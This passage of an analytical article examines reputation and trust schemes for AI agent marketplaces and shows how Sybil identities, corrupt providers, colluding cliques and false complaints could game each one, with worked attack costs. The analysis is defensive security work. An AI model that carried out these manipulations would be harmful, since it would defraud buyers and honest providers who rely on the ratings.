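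Other weights are slightly more accurate but easier to exploit. Weighting by the logarithm of spending raises accuracy to 23.6%. The paper's introduction pairs this figure with an attack cost of 20% of the buyers' spending, but the researchers calculated that cost with the fee-inclusive weights. Under the logarithm, a customer who has spent $1,000 has a weight of only ln(1,001) ≈ 6.9. An attacker can match that with 700 Sybil identities that spend a cent each, for $7 plus fees.

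Counting the days on which a customer bought something gives the best accuracy, 25.5%. Ramji and colleagues did not estimate the cost of attacking this method, because faking each day requires waiting a day as well as paying a fee. But under the amplified rating, 30 identities that each buy once on the same day can count as much as one customer who buys on 30 different days, so the attacker may not have to wait.

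An attacker also doesn't need to reach all 813 buyers. The largest had spent $12,612, and an attacker can rank first with that buyer alone for $291 under the amplified rating. This could be worth paying for a single large order, since the rating does not limit the order's size.

The accuracy figures show how well a rating predicts a buyer's next choice, not whether the choice was good. Ling and colleagues classified nearly two-thirds of x402 payments on Base as internal to groups of linked wallets. Wallets in such a group tend to pay the same providers, so a method based on fellow customers would easily predict their choices. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself but not payments within linked groups, so accuracy may be lower for independent buyers.

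### When the known provider belongs to the attacker

The limit on fake ratings fails if one of the buyer's current providers is corrupt. Suppose the buyer has paid P $4, and P secretly works with the attacker. A thousand Sybil identities each pay P $4, get it back, and then pay $4 to N, which belongs to the attacker. The same few dollars can circulate through all of them.

The flow rating still stops at 4, because the buyer has trusted P with only $4. The sum and amplified ratings both reach 4,000, because they give each fellow customer a copy of that $4. This copying makes the two ratings more accurate, but it also removes the protection that the flow rating keeps. The 2,000 payments would cost $34 at the assumed fee.

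A reputation farmer can create this situation without bribing anyone. It could sell currency rates for a cent per request, serve thousands of buyers well, and then use this service to promote a second one. For about $27 in fees, 800 Sybil identities would raise the second service's rating to $8 for a buyer who has made a single one-cent purchase. The farmer's early sales are genuine and give Anduin no basis for treating their provider as untrustworthy.

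The proof also assumes that the promoted provider has never served an honest customer. The agent with two hundred good one-dollar jobs has served many honest customers, and their payments earn it money while raising its rating. Bazaar would limit its thefts to $200, but a buyer using Anduin could still pay it $5,000 in advance.

Finally, the attack costs include everything paid to honest providers, even though the attacker gets services in return. If the attacker can recover 80% of the price by using or reselling those services, the $8,259 attack costs about $1,650. A company that already resells popular services could attack for even less by spreading its usual purchases over several wallets.

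Bazaar has the same weakness because its links have no direction. A fraudster can buy £1,000 worth of phones from honest sellers and resell them. The purchases create £1,000 of links, which the fraudster can then use to cheat customers who trust those sellers.

In *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, Shi and Joo (2025) rely on reputable payers instead of the buyer's own providers. Their method, TraceRank, starts from reputation scores that payers have earned elsewhere, so payments from any number of fresh wallets add nothing. They report no simulated attacks, and their formula can be exploited. A service with no outside reputation scores α times the average score of its payers, weighted by payment size and age. With α = 0.85, a service whose only payment is one cent from a wallet that scores 100 gets a score of 85, the same as if fifty such wallets had made large payments.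 One corrupt wallet with a high score could therefore promote a thousand services for $10. Payments from fresh wallets also lower the average, so someone could use them to reduce a competitor's score.

### Trust that a payment uses up

*AgentValve* moves Bazaar's reservations to a blockchain and gives the links a direction. When a buyer is satisfied with a $50 job, their trust in the provider grows by $50, but the provider's trust in them does not grow. The purchases made by the fraudster who bought phones would therefore earn them no trust as a seller. For each payment, a smart contract checks the route, transfers the money and reserves the capacity in a single step, so two orders placed at the same time cannot rely on the same trust.

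At any moment, honest agents could lose at most the total capacity of the links from them to the attacker's identities. The researchers tested this bound on a network of 1,055 owners of registered agents on Ethereum, built from 12,527 transfers between them. They treated five groups of owners as attackers in turn and attached up to 10,000 Sybil identities to each group. For comparison, they used two simple policies that set spending limits, one by the number of positive reports and the other by the reported value.

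With 10,000 Sybil identities, both simple policies allowed 10,000 times the original exposure, while AgentValve's exposure did not change. The test confirms that the software follows its rule, but it is weak evidence about real attacks because the proof already implied AgentValve's result, and the researchers had designed the other two policies so that exposure grew in proportion to the number of reports. They also treated every past transfer as a satisfactory purchase, which is optimistic given how many payments between agents' wallets are fictitious.

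The limit caps losses at any one moment, but not total losses. Suppose an agent with $200 of trust sells translations with errors that customers discover only after the feedback deadline. AgentValve treats their silence as neutral feedback and releases the trust, so the agent can take another $200. After ten rounds it has taken $2,000. With a later deadline, customers would catch more of these errors in time, but honest agents' trust would be tied up for longer. Positive feedback also raises the limit, so a reputation farmer can still steal about as much as it has earned through real work.

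### Complaints as a weapon

If complaints destroy trust, a malicious buyer can use them for sabotage. It sends a payment to an accomplice through honest agents' links, then complains. The accomplice keeps the money, and the links lose capacity.

AgentValve limits how much trust between honest agents an attacker can destroy. A route can have at most H links, and the attacker can reach the honest part of the network only through links it created by paying honest agents. For each dollar of trust it destroys on one of these entry links, the attacker can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents. With H = 6, an attacker that has paid honest agents $100 can destroy at most $500 of trust between honest agents.

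On the Ethereum network, five attackers with strong links destroyed an average of 3.6 dollars per dollar paid when routes were limited to eight links. The average fell to about 3.1 when the limit was 16, because long routes often include a link with little capacity. On an artificial chain whose links had equal capacity, the attack reached the theoretical maximum of 15.

Which links the attacker destroys may matter more than the total. Removing the most central link from the Ethereum network disconnected 11.8% of the pairs that trust had connected, compared with an average of 0.3% for a random link. A denser artificial network was much less fragile, so the danger should shrink as the market grows.

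The attacker's $100 also buys services, and if a seller refunds the money, the trust that the payment created remains. Sabotage can therefore cost well below $100. An attacker can also block routes without complaining, by sending payments to an accomplice and leaving the trust reserved until the deadline. It can repeat this for little more than the network fees. The paper mentions shorter routes and limits on simultaneous requests as possible remedies but leaves them to future work.

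### A clique that grades itself

AgentRank-UC, the ranking method in *Internet 3.0*, doesn't use payments. It calculates one score from how often agents call each other and another from how well the calls went, including their success, quality, speed, cost and risk. If x is an agent's usage score and y its competence score, its rank is proportional to

xᵖ · y¹⁻ᵖ,

where p is between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of usage. A popular but poor agent therefore ranks below one that does well on both measures.

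In the simulation, a clique of 5 to 10 agents mostly called one another. Ranking by usage alone gave the clique 14 to 17% of the total score, depending on the task. AgentRank-UC, which combines usage and competence, gave it 11 to 12%, and ranking by competence alone gave it 8 to 9%. Adding competence to usage reduced the clique's share, but using competence alone reduced it more. If the simulation had 100 agents, like the paper's earlier experiments, an equal share would have been 5 to 10%.

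This clique was easier to resist than a real one would be. Its members inflated only the number of calls, not their outcomes, which the simulation determined. The simulation also made the members slower and riskier than average. In the proposed system, callers report the outcomes themselves, so members could report perfect results for each other. The paper's proof of resistance to Sybil identities assumes that collusion doesn't improve competence scores, but false reports would improve them.

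The paper proposes comparing the number of calls each side reports and auditing 1 to 5% of reporting pairs. Two accomplices can easily agree on a number, so the audits would have to expose the false outcomes.

### What newcomers lose

A newcomer to Bazaar starts with no flow to anyone, as with maximum flow in general. A friend can vouch for the newcomer by risking some of the friend's own links. Otherwise, the newcomer can post a stake with the marketplace, which creates links of the same value to random users.

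Anduin has no ratings for a buyer who has never paid anyone, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that such buyers start with a list of approved providers. A buyer also cannot see a new provider until one of the buyer's fellow customers pays it. The accuracy test does not measure how much this matters, because it left out providers with fewer than two customers. Even so, 9.3% of the 813 buyers next chose a provider that was not among the candidates.

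An honest newcomer could get onto the list quickly the way an attacker would, by buying from popular providers and then paying itself from the same wallets. This would cost as much as an attack, and few providers could afford it. Ling and colleagues matched the x402 services advertised for Base to 811 payment addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment. Half of those 624 had earned less than about $4 in total, while a top-ten place with all 813 buyers costs $1,145 under the amplified rating.

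A newcomer to AgentValve that pays a nonrefundable $20 fee receives $20 of trust from a designated starting agent, which the design assumes is honest. A thief who pays the fee and steals $20 only breaks even, but an honest provider has to pay the fee too. Trust can also be scarce after entry. On the Ethereum network, 44% of sampled payments exceeded the trust available between the two parties, regardless of how many links the route could use.

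AgentRank-UC is more generous to newcomers because it guarantees every agent a minimum score, but this makes free identities valuable. Suppose an attacker adds 900 Sybil identities to a market of 100 honest agents, and the system reserves 15% of the total usage score to divide equally among all agents. The attacker then gets at least 13.5% of the total before any of its identities has done a job. The paper allows larger minimums for verified agents, which would reduce the attacker's share but would require someone to verify them.
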